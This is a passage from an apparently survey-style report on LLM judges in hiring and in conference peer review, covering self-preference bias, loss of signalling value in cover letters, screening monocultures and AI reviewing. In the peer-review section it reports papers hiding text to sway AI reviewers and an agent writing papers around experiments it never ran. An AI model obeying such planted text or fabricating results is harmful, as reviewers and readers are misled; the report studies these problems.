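Xu and colleagues also simulated how the preference might affect a shortlist. In each run they drew five candidates from one occupation and entered each twice, once with the applicant's own summary and once with a summary written by the judge. The judge then picked four of the ten entries. An unbiased judge would pick two of each kind on average.

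They did this 30 times for each of the 24 occupations, with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 as judges. Candidates whose summaries the judge had written were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The gap was widest in business fields such as sales and accounting, and narrowest in fields such as agriculture and the car trade.

The paper doesn't give a formula for these percentages. If "60% more likely" has its ordinary meaning, about 2.5 of the four places would go to candidates with AI summaries and 1.5 to the others. If it means a difference between selection rates, like the figures above, the split would be 3.5 to 0.5.

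The simulation assumes that half the applicants use exactly the employer's model and the other half use no AI at all. Every candidate competes against another with the same career, so qualifications can't outweigh the summary. The judge again reads only summaries, and nobody reviews its choice. In a real pool, differences in experience would decide many of the selections, and if every applicant used the same model, none would gain an advantage. No employer took part, so the 23% to 60% figure describes how three models chose among short texts under these conditions, not how many more interviews a real applicant would get.

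### Newer models and cover letters

Pagan and colleagues asked whether it matters which model applicants use when all of them use AI. They took ten real job ads and 50 resumes for each, and each of eleven models wrote a cover letter for every candidate. Nine of those models then scored each candidate from 1 to 10 on the letter alone, the resume alone and both together, four times each, for a total of 414,000 evaluations.

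| | Xu and colleagues | Pagan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Resume summaries of 30–80 words | Cover letters of about 350–400 words |
| Writers | Applicants and nine models | Eleven models, no people |
| Judges | Nine models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 | Nine mostly newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Task | Pick one of two, with no job specified | Score one application for a specific job |
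| Main finding | Strong preference for the judge's own text over the applicant's | Judges largely agree on which models write the best letters, with a smaller preference for their own |

When judges saw only the letter, letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate, and letters by Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 0.53 below. When they also saw the resume, the best model's advantage shrank to 0.12. For comparison, well-matched candidates scored 2.25 points higher than moderately matched ones on their resumes alone. The choice of model could therefore decide between two close candidates, but it would rarely make a weak one look strong.

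Self-preference was also small. With both documents, it was largest for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored its own letters 0.22 above average. But the nine judges together scored those letters 0.10 above average, so only about half of the 0.22 was specific to DeepSeek V4 Flash. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no preference for its own letters.

To test how this might affect a shortlist, the researchers ranked the 50 candidates for each job by resume alone. They then gave the top 25 candidates letters written by one model and the bottom 25 candidates letters written by another, and counted how many of the bottom group moved into the top half. In the worst combination, the small Llama model wrote letters for the stronger candidates and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote them for the weaker ones. About two of the 25 stronger candidates lost their place because of this difference in models. About two more would have lost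 theirs anyway, because adding letters changed some scores even when the same model wrote them for both groups.

That combination is unlikely in practice. Pagan and colleagues chose the two smallest models to represent applicants who run a model on their own laptop because they can't afford a subscription. Most people who can't afford one would more likely use the free version of a popular chatbot. The researchers also used software to match resumes to jobs, so none of these candidates had applied for the job they were matched with.

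The two studies found effects of very different sizes, but they don't contradict each other. The second study included no human-written letters, so it can't show whether newer judges still prefer AI text to human text as strongly as GPT-4o did. The format probably matters too, since *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that self-preference was much stronger when a judge compared two answers than when it scored one at a time. The two hiring studies also drew on the same LiveCareer collection, so they don't test two independent groups of applicants. Neither covers the leading models of late 2026.

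### Do judges recognise their own text?

Xu and colleagues suggest that the models recognise their own writing. They cite a 2024 experiment by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng in which models that were better at identifying their own output also favoured it more. But this is a correlation, and another explanation fits it as well.

A language model gives every text a probability, and its own writing usually gets a high one. If a model acting as a judge favours predictable text, it will favour its own writing even without recognising it, as well as similar writing by people or other models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) lists several studies that connect judges' preferences to this kind of familiarity.

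Researchers can separate the two explanations by keeping the text the same and changing only its supposed author. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that judges scored a text differently depending on whether they were told it was their own or another model's. Familiarity can't explain the difference because the words were identical. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that when models were told they were a different model, their preferences followed the identity they had been given rather than their real one.

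Belief about authorship can therefore bias a judge. But resumes aren't normally labeled with the model that wrote them, so a screening model would first have to recognize its own writing from the text. The label experiments don't show that it does.

Evidence from job applications fits shared taste better than self-recognition. One example is GPT-4o's preference for other models' polishing. Another comes from Pagan and colleagues, who measured features of each letter such as length, readability, emotional tone and similarity to the job ad. All nine judges rewarded similarity to the job ad, which mattered nearly three times as much as readability, the next most important feature. Together, the measured features explained almost exactly as much of the variation in scores as the writing model's identity did (0.910 against 0.911). Self-recognition isn't needed to explain why nine judges from four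 companies liked the same letters, but it remains possible, since a model could use the same features to recognise its own style.

Some apparent self-preference may also come from judges that can't tell good answers from bad ones. If a maths problem is too hard for a model, it may pick its own wrong answer over a correct one because it can't see the mistake. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one by another model. If the judge picks the replacement just as often, authorship makes no difference.

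In one set of general questions, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gave its own inferior answers an average 39.1% chance of winning, only 6.8 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. Google's Gemma 2 gave its own inferior answers a 43.5% chance, 22.9 points more than it gave other models'. Across the earlier experiments that Roytburg and colleagues repeated, half of the self-preference results lost statistical significance. In their introduction, they attribute an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty, although they describe that figure differently in the abstract. The judges were mostly small or older models, and none of the tasks involved hiring. Still, the resume experiment lacked this kind of swap between a judge's own answers and other models' answers.

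Newer models differ in how leniently they judge their own work. Pombal and colleagues had models judge answers against lists of requirements that software could check, and counted how often they passed an answer that should have failed. On programming problems, GPT-5 made this mistake about 20 times as often with its own code as with code by unrelated models. It rarely made the mistake, since 97% of its verdicts were correct. It may also have overlooked the same bugs when judging as when writing. On medical conversations, where a vote among other judges set the reference verdict, GPT-5 was about 1.5 times as likely to be too lenient with itself as with others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was no more lenient with itself than with others.

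### The same qualifications, presented differently

A screening model may also react to how a resume is presented, regardless of who wrote it. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations, with known differences in skills and experience. They gave each candidate a plain bulleted resume and four variants: one with redundant phrases, one in paragraphs, one in AI-polished prose, and one with the kind of layout errors that occur when software extracts text from a file. An automatic check removed versions that had lost a required fact or gained a skill.

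The models scored each resume separately, and the researchers then compared the scores of two candidates for the same job. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gave the stronger candidate the higher score 78.1% of the time, the best result among the models. But when both resumes changed from bullets to another form, the outcome changed in 29.6% of cases for Llama and 41.4% for Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model.

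The formula counts a change from a tie to a narrow win as a flip, as well as a reversal in which the loser becomes the winner. If two candidates both scored 80 with bullets, then 81 and 80 after polishing, that would count. Three of the 15 possible pairs in each occupation were equally qualified, so some flips were unfair to no one. Both candidates always received the same treatment, so the figures don't show how much an applicant gains by being the only one to polish a resume.

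Chen and Xiao show that small models' rankings of invented candidates can depend on formatting. For one model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, layout errors caused the most ranking flips (47.2%), ahead of AI polish (40.4%). A badly converted file could therefore matter as much as the applicant's choice of writing tool. They did not test larger commercial models.

In practice, AI rewriting often changes the facts as well. Pappalardo (2026), in *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment*, had three open-weight models tailor real resumes to job postings. A single rewrite replaced more than half of the top five candidates in a pool of 20. Depending on the model and prompt, a check flagged 37% to 74% of the rewritten sentences as unsupported by the original resume. Correcting or cutting the unsupported content removed nearly all of the improved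 match with the posting, but more than a third of the original top five still lost their places. The study ranked candidates by a similarity score between resume and posting, not by a language model's judgment, so the figures may not carry over to LLM screening.

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested whether screening models detect real differences in qualifications. They used GPT-5.6 to write resumes for 14 jobs in India and then made versions with required qualifications removed or preferred ones added. Four open-weight models from 2025 and 2026, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged the 210 resumes in six ways, such as a yes-or-no decision, a score out of 100 and a choice between two candidates.

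Scores out of 100 best reflected the differences between resumes. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3 gave the basic resume an average of 72.0, and 59.5 after the researchers removed three required qualifications. When it only had to decide whether to shortlist the candidate, it shortlisted both versions every time. But interpreting a score requires knowing which model gave it, because the cutoff that best matched a model's own shortlisting decisions ranged from 53 to 73 across the four models.

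When the models compared two resumes, all four favoured the one presented second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra picked the stronger candidate less than half the time when that candidate came first. Xu and colleagues randomised the order, so this bias can't explain their average result, but it could decide individual comparisons in a real screening system.

The models also had trouble with missing information, as in Fox and colleagues' tests of visit notes. When asked to mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear, all four reliably found the added ones. But when three required qualifications were missing, detection ranged from 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 26% for MiniMax-M3. An applicant could therefore benefit if they or their writing model left out a weakness, without making a false statement.

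### Reducing the preference

Xu and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was an instruction for the judge to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the resumes and to focus on content quality. The second was a majority vote among the judge and two small Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, which had shown little or no self-preference.

The last column below, which is not from the paper, shows what would happen if two coin flips replaced the small models. The coins would agree half the time, deciding the vote at random. When they disagreed, the judge would decide, so the judge's preference is exactly halved.

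| Judge | No remedy | Instruction | Vote with two small models | Vote with two coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3 | 79 | 30 | 23 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 | 36 |

The instruction worked well for Llama 3.3 but left most of the preference in the other two. Xu and colleagues designed it to disrupt self-recognition, but it mentions only people and AI in general, not the judge's own writing, so it could just as well have worked by weakening a preference for AI prose.

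The vote did more, but the panel still picked the judge's text 61% to 65% of the time, a preference of 23 to 30 points. Much of the reduction could have come from randomness, since the coins produce most of it. The 1-billion-parameter model showed almost no consistent pattern in its choices when it judged its own summaries. A fairer decision helps an employer little if it is also more random, and Xu and colleagues don't report whether the vote picked better summaries.

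A panel of capable models looks more promising. Pombal and colleagues combined five large judges from different model families on an instruction-following test. The vote was at least as accurate as the individual judges and less biased, though some self-preference remained. The judges' quality contributed more to this result than their variety did. But a vote can cancel only the preferences that the judges don't share. All nine judges in the cover letter study marked down letters by the small, locally run models, so a vote among them would do the same. If capable judges all prefer AI prose to human prose, a panel of them won't help an applicant who writes without AI.

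Showing the judge more evidence may help that applicant more. In the cover letter study, adding the resume cut the best writing model's advantage by almost three quarters. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from the most biased judge to the least, but DeepSeek V3.2's rankings depended more on the writing model once it had the resume.

An employer would therefore have to test its own system with the documents and questions it uses. It could have several models reword a sample of past applications without changing the facts, run every version through the screening model, and count how many places on the shortlist change. Pagan and colleagues recommend repeating such audits regularly because the order of preferred models changes with each update. They note that the European Union's AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk and requires an assessment of it, but current guidance doesn't cover bias linked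 to the applicant's choice of AI model.

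## Application letters that stop distinguishing applicants, and employers that share a screener

A screening model's bias toward its own writing style matters only when a model reads the application, but AI writing can also make applications less useful to human readers. If everyone can send a polished, tailored letter, sending one no longer shows that an applicant is unusually able or keen.

### Why a tailored letter is informative

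Writing a letter for a particular job is easier for applicants who could do the job well, because they can explain in a few minutes how they would go about it. Other applicants would first have to work out what the job involves, and those with little interest in it may not bother. An employer can therefore learn something from a tailored letter even if the job involves no writing. Economists call this *signalling*. In Michael Spence's 1973 theory, an action reveals a hidden quality if it is easier for people who have the quality than for people who lack it.

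Suppose 100 freelancers apply for a coding job and 40 of them could do it well. A tailored letter improves an applicant's chance of getting the job by an amount worth $5. Writing one takes a suitable applicant $2 worth of time and an unsuitable one $8 worth. Suitable applicants gain $3 by writing and the others would lose $3, so only the 40 suitable ones write, and the employer can choose among the tailored letters.

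Now suppose an LLM cuts the cost of a tailored letter to ten cents for anyone who uses it. Unsuitable applicants who use it then also gain from sending one, and as more of them do, the employer can infer less from a letter about whether an applicant is suitable.

| Unsuitable applicants who use the LLM | Tailored letters | Chance that the writer is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 100% |
| 1 of 60 | 41 | 98% |
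| 30 of 60 | 70 | 57% |
| All 60 | 100 | 40% |

In the last row, choosing an applicant with a tailored letter is no better than choosing one at random. This can happen even if no letter contains a false statement. Suitable applicants lose out even if they still write their own letters, because the employer can't tell them from the rest.

### What happened on a freelance website

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested this theory on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short letter. They studied about 2.7 million applications for 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, comparing jobs posted before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with later ones.

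To measure tailoring, the researchers had Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model, answer nine questions about each letter and give 0, 1 or 2 points for each answer. Five questions, which counted double, covered tailoring, such as whether the applicant had clearly read the job post and understood how complex the task was. The other four covered relevant skills, experience, English and tone. A letter lost all its tailoring points if it was nearly identical to another by the same freelancer. The researchers then scaled the total to run from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

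| | Before ChatGPT | After 26 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Value to employers of a letter one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value to employers of a reputation one standard deviation better | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star job for each three points on the letter | 4.7 percentage points | 0.8 points, indistinguishable from zero |

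The dollar values come from employers' choices. Before ChatGPT, improving a letter by one standard deviation raised an applicant's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the price by $25.67. Prices ranged from $30 to $250. The last row covers only freelancers who got the job, and compares people with similar prices and reputations.

Letters used to predict good work largely because they reflected effort. Before ChatGPT, a given freelancer's letters were more tailored when they spent longer on the application, although the average time spent was only about a minute and a half. In April 2023 the website introduced its own AI writing tool. Letters from the tool averaged 11.9 points, and among those letters, more time spent on the application was associated with a lower score.

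Letter scores varied more after ChatGPT than before, so employers could still tell a better letter from a worse one, but they could no longer learn much about the freelancer from the difference. Average applications per job also rose from 29 to 63, and busier employers may have read letters less closely. That could explain part of the fall in how much employers valued letters, but it does not easily explain why better letters stopped predicting good work.

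People made the hiring decisions in this market. Software ranked the applications, but mainly by the freelancer's track record and never by the content of the letter. The fall in the value of tailored letters is therefore evidence that the letters became less informative, not that a judging model was biased.

A model did score the letters for the research, however, and it may have overrated AI-written ones. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, avoided that risk by measuring tailoring only by comparing the words in a letter with the words in the job post. They studied 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs on the same website between January and September 2023. After the writing tool arrived, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private chats that the employer starts with an applicant) weakened by 52%.

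The link between tailoring and employers' responses weakened by 70% for letters that freelancers wrote with the tool and by 36% for the rest. Some of the rest may have been written with ChatGPT, but the weaker link for these letters suggests that employers discounted tailored letters in general, including those that people wrote themselves. Employers who had hired on the site before discounted tailored letters more than newcomers did. The two studies' results agree, but both cover the same website and tool, so they don't show that other job markets changed in the same way.

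### Who gets hired without the signal

The effect on who gets hired is harder to measure because nobody observes a freelancer's true ability. Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect with a mathematical model of the pre-ChatGPT market. They inferred each freelancer's ability and costs from the time spent on the application and the price asked, then simulated the same market with letters that carried no information.

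In the simulation, employers hired freelancers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The change also depended on what it cost a freelancer to take on the job.

| Change in how often employers hired them | Lowest fifth of costs | Highest fifth of costs |
|---|---|---|
| Top fifth of ability | −15% | −24% |
| Bottom fifth of ability | +14% | +39% |

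Able freelancers with high costs lost the most because they couldn't compete on price once their letters stopped helping them. More able freelancers tended to have higher costs in this market, so the average winning price fell by 5%. Employers got less able workers but paid them less, and ended up about as well off as before. Freelancers as a group lost about 4% of their benefit from the market.

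These hires are simulated, and the simulation removes signalling completely, whereas real employers still gave tailored letters some weight in 2024. The estimates also depend on the theory they illustrate, because the model estimates ability from effort on the assumption that more able people find it easier to write a good application.

In the real market, the share of jobs that led to a hire fell to 97% of its earlier level after ChatGPT's release, and the completion rate to 99%. Cui and colleagues also saw no visible change in hiring, completion or pay in the months after the tool's launch. These stable totals are reassuring for employers, but the shift that the simulation predicts could still have happened, because a market can fill just as many jobs with different people.

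### When writing help improves hiring

Better writing can also help an employer by making an applicant's skills easier to see. Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) call this the "clarity view" of resume writing, in contrast to the "signaling view", and provide the clearest evidence for it in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*. In June and July 2021, 480,948 people signed up to a large online job market, and a random half had software check the profile that served as their resume. The software suggested corrections to spelling, grammar and style but didn't write the text.

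Among approved members who had written a profile, employers hired 3.1% of those without help within a month. The help raised this by 8%, to about 3.3%. Members with help didn't apply for more jobs or ask for higher pay. Employers' private ratings afterwards averaged 8.84 out of 10 for workers with help and 8.835 for the others, which suggests that the corrections hadn't disguised weak workers.

The ratings are weaker evidence than they look. The help accounted for only about one in 13 of the group's hires. Even if employers had rated those extra workers a full point lower, the group's average would have fallen by less than 0.1, which is within the margin of error. Van Inwegen and colleagues are more confident that they would have noticed a difference in quality.

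This result and the decline on Freelancer.com can both be true, partly because the help was different: correcting a general profile doesn't make it look as if the applicant put effort into a particular application. Before ChatGPT, Freelancer.com employers valued the points that Galdin and Silbert's score gave for tailoring, but the researchers couldn't detect that employers valued the points for skills, experience, English and tone.

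How much help improves an applicant's chances also depends on how many others get it. Suppose ten equally good applicants compete for one job, so each has a 10% chance. If one gets help that raises her chance to 10.8%, the other nine lose 0.8 percentage points between them. If all ten get the same help, each is back at 10%. In the 2021 experiment, the newcomers with help competed against newcomers without it and against established members, so some of their extra hires may have displaced those competitors. Van Inwegen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure this, though they expect the effect to be small. Help for everyone could still improve hiring if clearer resumes led to better matches, but an experiment that helps only some applicants can't show by how much.

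In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) tested how generative AI affects employers' judgment. According to Columbia Business School, more than 1,100 people each wrote four job applications or startup pitches, two in their own field and two outside it, with access to ChatGPT for one of each pair. More than 800 evaluators, including hiring managers and investors, then tried to identify the real experts. Their screening was 4% to 9% less accurate when the writers had access to ChatGPT. But ChatGPT made screening more accurate for writers from non-English-speaking countries, perhaps because these writers' English had hidden their expertise.

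### Rejection by every employer

An employer that misjudges an applicant does less harm if the applicant can still get a job elsewhere. Applying elsewhere protects applicants less when employers tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose every employer rejects half of its applicants. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all of them reject a given person halves with each application. If all the employers use the same test, anyone rejected by one is rejected by all. The middle column below assumes that employers use different tests that reward similar things, so half of the applicants each have a 70% chance of rejection at every employer and the other half have a 30% chance.

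| Applications | Independent decisions | Partly correlated decisions | Identical decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 6% | 12% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 50% |

The total number of rejections is the same in all three columns. Correlation concentrates them on fewer people.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, looked for this pattern in records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. The games measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each position, pymetrics trains a model on the game results of at least 50 current employees, and the model recommends an applicant or doesn't. The company reuses an applicant's results for other positions for 330 days.

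The data cover 3.4 million people who sent 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. On average, a position's model did not recommend 41.8% of applicants. The researchers count this as a rejection, although the employer made the final decision. *Systemic rejection* means that a person is rejected for every position they apply for.

About 10% of people who applied for four positions experienced systemic rejection, as did 4% of those who applied for ten. If every position had independently rejected half of its applicants, the shares would have been about 6% and 0.1%, as in the table above. Bommasani and colleagues used a more exact baseline, calculated from each position's own rejection rate, and found more systemic rejection than would be expected if rejections were independent, for every number of applications. Only 522 people applied for ten positions,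 so 4% is about 21 people, and 84% of applicants applied for just one.

It is less clear how much of the excess comes from sharing a vendor, because recruiters who share no software also often reject the same weak applicants. For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections in that experiment were close to the independent baseline. But Kline and colleagues had designed the resumes to be about equally attractive, so employers had few real differences to agree on. The pymetrics data include no separate measure of applicants' ability, so they can't show how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

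In a simulation, applying for more jobs reduced the risk of systemic rejection. The researchers had pymetrics score 939 of the applicants with 495 of its models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. People apply for far fewer than 495 jobs, however. When the simulation included only positions that shared applicants with those a person had actually applied for, it took 25 applications to bring the risk below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent.

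Pooling employers' results can also hide group differences. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. That gap is within the usual US guideline, under which a group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the highest group's. When the researchers checked each position separately, they found that in 10.6% of positions the rate for Black applicants fell below that guideline and the difference was statistically significant. Black applicants sent about a quarter of their applications to those positions.

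Almost all of these assessments date from before ChatGPT, and the models scored games instead of text, so no AI-written resumes were involved. Bommasani and colleagues warn that the results may differ for resume screening. In the study by Pagan and colleagues, the nine models that judged cover letters largely agreed on which models wrote the best ones. If employers relied on such models, an applicant could face the same preferences at several companies, even ones that bought from different vendors.

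### What employers use instead of letters

Employers on Freelancer.com relied more on track records. Cui and colleagues found that the link between reputation and callbacks became 22% stronger after the writing tool was introduced. Galdin and Silbert's figures show the same shift. Before ChatGPT, employers valued a better letter and a better reputation about equally, but by 2024 they valued a better reputation three times as much as a better letter.

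Track records are harder to fake than letters, and the market kept filling jobs. But Galdin and Silbert estimate that the information employers can see about a freelancer, including reputation, explains only about 3% of the differences in ability that letters used to signal. People who have never had a job on the site also have no track record there, and they made up 71% of applicants before ChatGPT and 84% afterwards. Cui and colleagues expect the loss of letters as a signal to be worse in markets with fewer alternatives, such as college admissions or first jobs.

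*Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) models an employer that can see qualifications and work history but must infer everything else from what applicants report. The more applicants with similar records differ in how easily they can manipulate their reports, the closer the best hiring rule comes to ignoring those reports. To keep some of the reports' value, Qian and Yu propose a two-track system in which the employer accepts people with strong records directly and lets some of those it would otherwise exclude compete through their reports.

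Employers can also ask applicants to complete a task without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) suggests that tests that prohibit AI may restore a signal's value. It cites the programming forum Stack Overflow, where answers became longer and showed more expertise after a ban on AI-generated content, but fewer people took part.

The most direct evidence from hiring comes from interviews conducted by AI. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025), the recruitment company micro1 had an AI system interview applicants for 30 to 40 minutes and rate their skills. In one experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed the interview, and the researchers randomly assigned whether a recruiter saw each applicant's resume alone or with the AI's report. Hiring managers then interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which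 group they came from. They passed 46% of the candidates recruiters had chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it.

In a second experiment with 34,493 applicants for a junior programming job, candidates from the process with an AI interview passed 20 percentage points more often. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of about 1 to 34 points in the first experiment and −3 to 43 in the second. The researchers didn't measure how well anyone later did the job, and two of the four have ties to micro1.

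The interviews seem to help partly by checking what applicants write. In the second experiment, about 21% of those who completed the interview had listed a required skill on their resume but were rated by the AI as entirely unfamiliar with it. An independent expert who reviewed 60 recordings agreed with 96% of the AI's judgments on whether a candidate had shown any skill. In older data from the same company, the interview results improved predictions of who would pass the final interview more for junior candidates than for experienced ones, who have more of a track record.

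Three quarters of the invited applicants never completed the interview. Those who did were somewhat more likely to report a new job on LinkedIn five months later, even if they failed, which suggests they were searching harder. Spending time on the interview may therefore signal interest, as writing a tailored letter once did. But the interview can also put off people an employer wants. Aka and colleagues cite an experiment by Avery and colleagues with roughly 3,000 applicants for US technology jobs, in which requiring a recorded interview that AI would evaluate cut the number who continued by about 53%. The most qualified applicants and women were the most likely to drop out.

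A vendor could reduce that burden by letting applicants reuse one interview for several employers, much as pymetrics reuses its game results. A candidate who did worse than usual in the interview, or whom the AI misjudged, would then have the same poor rating with every employer that used that interview.

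## Research papers written and reviewed by AI

Whether a conference accepts a paper depends heavily on the write-up, because few reviewers have time to rerun the experiment or check the proof, even when they doubt the paper. AI models now write parts of many papers and parts of an even larger share of reviews.

### How a conference reviews a paper

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, which review full papers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the process at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In 2026, 17,886 ICML reviewers handled 24,661 submissions, nearly four times the number submitted in 2023. Many reviewers have their own papers in the same round, because ICML requires qualified authors to review.

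Typically, three or four reviewers read each paper without knowing who wrote it, comment on it and give it a score. The authors reply, and the reviewers can change their scores. An area chair then leads a discussion and writes a *metareview*, which sums up the reviews and recommends a decision. Senior organisers make the final decision. They can also *desk-reject* a paper, which means rejecting it for breaking a rule, regardless of its reviews.

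AI models can contribute to papers, reviews and metareviews. Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI text, flagged 21% of 75,800 reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) as entirely AI-generated, according to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026). It classified 9% of the papers as more than half AI-written and 61% as mostly or entirely human-written, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) found signs of substantial AI writing in up to 49% of area chairs' metareviews at ICLR 2025.

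### Rules for reviewers and authors

Conferences have different rules on how reviewers may use LLMs. The table is based on a comparison by Kim and colleagues and on ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*.

| Conference | What reviewers may use an LLM for |
|---|---|
| CVPR 2026 and ECCV 2026 (computer vision) | Nothing |
| CHI (human-computer interaction) | Correcting language, without giving the LLM the paper |
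| NeurIPS 2025 (machine learning) | Correcting language and understanding background concepts |
| ICML 2026 | Nothing under one policy; under the other, understanding the paper and polishing their own text |
| ICLR 2027 | Help with writing, if they disclose it and also submit their original, self-written assessment |

According to ICML's *LLM Policy*, the conference offered two policies because some authors didn't want anyone to give their papers to an LLM, while many reviewers already worked with one. In an anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used an LLM anyway, and 36.5% of those allowed limited help reported at least one forbidden use, such as asking the model for a paper's weaknesses.

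Detection software suggests even wider LLM use. In a sample of reviews, it classified only 52% of those for papers under the ban as human-written, and 37% of those for other papers. But detectors often flag reviews that a person wrote and an LLM only polished. Polishing also broke the ban, but the reviewer still judges the paper.

ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to include a section disclosing AI use in tasks such as proposing hypotheses or helping with proofs. It only recommends disclosing AI editing for readability. The NeurIPS 2026 track for position papers went further and required authors to write the text substantially themselves. NeurIPS (2026) argued that AI-generated text shifts the work of verification from the author to the reviewer.

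ICLR has also limited submissions for 2027. Each author can submit at most 20 papers, and only one that has no author qualified to review. In explaining the limits, ICLR wrote that AI can now produce "paper-shaped objects" for people who can't verify the main claims. Like a cover letter, a finished paper is weaker evidence of its author's effort than it used to be.

### Papers with messages for AI reviewers

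In 2025, people discovered that some ICML papers contained hidden text meant to make AI reviewers score them favourably. This is a clear case of strategic writing, since the text had nothing to do with the research and human readers weren't supposed to see it. Several conferences responded with bans and detection measures, according to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*.

ICML also began checking whether reviewers under the 2026 ban had given papers to an LLM. In March, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) announced that 398 reviewers had broken the rules and that ICML had desk-rejected their own papers as a penalty. This removed 497 papers, about 2% of submissions.

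The organisers estimated that the check had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing even one false alarm across roughly 53,000 reviews, and they verified every flagged case by hand. But the check detects only one kind of violation. It flagged about 1.5% of the reviews, while 22.5% of reviewers admitted using an LLM.

Even when hidden messages are banned, authors can still tailor their papers to an AI reviewer in ways that most conferences allow, such as having an LLM polish the prose.

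### A simulated conference

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested how AI reviewers judge AI-written papers. They collected 100 human-written ICLR submissions, ten on each of ten topics. They gave each paper's keywords to a research agent, which searched the literature, chose an idea, designed an experiment and wrote its own paper on the same subject. The agent used two DeepSeek models, R1 and V3.

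A review agent then assessed all 200 papers by simulating the conference process. Three simulated reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 10, simulated authors replied, the reviewers reconsidered, and a simulated area chair added a rating. A paper passed if its average was at least 6. In a preliminary test on 100 real submissions, half of which ICLR had accepted, the agent's decisions matched the conference's 73.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

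| | Human-written papers | AI-written papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in the first round | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Higher score than its counterpart on the same topic | 26% | 66% |
| Accepted in the first round | 49% | 78% |
| Rejected papers that the researchers had revised | 35 | 22 |
| Average score of those papers before revision | 5.66 | 5.79 |
| Average score after one revision | 6.02 | 6.09 |

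The first-round averages differ by only 0.28 points, but both are so close to the threshold of 6 that this small difference put many more AI papers above it. The same pattern appeared when GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 reviewed the papers, so a DeepSeek model's preference for its own writing can't be the whole explanation. Several models seem to have similar preferences, as in the hiring experiments.

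Li and colleagues had annotators compare the 15 pairs in which the models most strongly favored the AI paper over the human one. The annotators preferred the human paper in 56.7% of cases and the AI paper in 33.3%. People and models would probably disagree less about a typical pair, because the researchers chose the pairs where the AI paper's lead was largest.

A more basic flaw in the AI papers was that the research agent never ran its experiments. Running them would have made the simulation too slow, so the agent predicted the results and wrote its papers around the predictions. The review agent, which saw only the papers, accepted 78 of the 100, though a reviewer who could check whether the experiments had been run would have had grounds to reject all 100.

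### Why revision raised the scores

An LLM then revised the rejected papers up to five times in response to the reviews. The human papers gained 0.36 points from the first revision, slightly more than the AI papers' 0.30. All the AI papers had passed after two revisions, but 5% of the human papers had still not passed after five, including one that ICLR had accepted in 2024.

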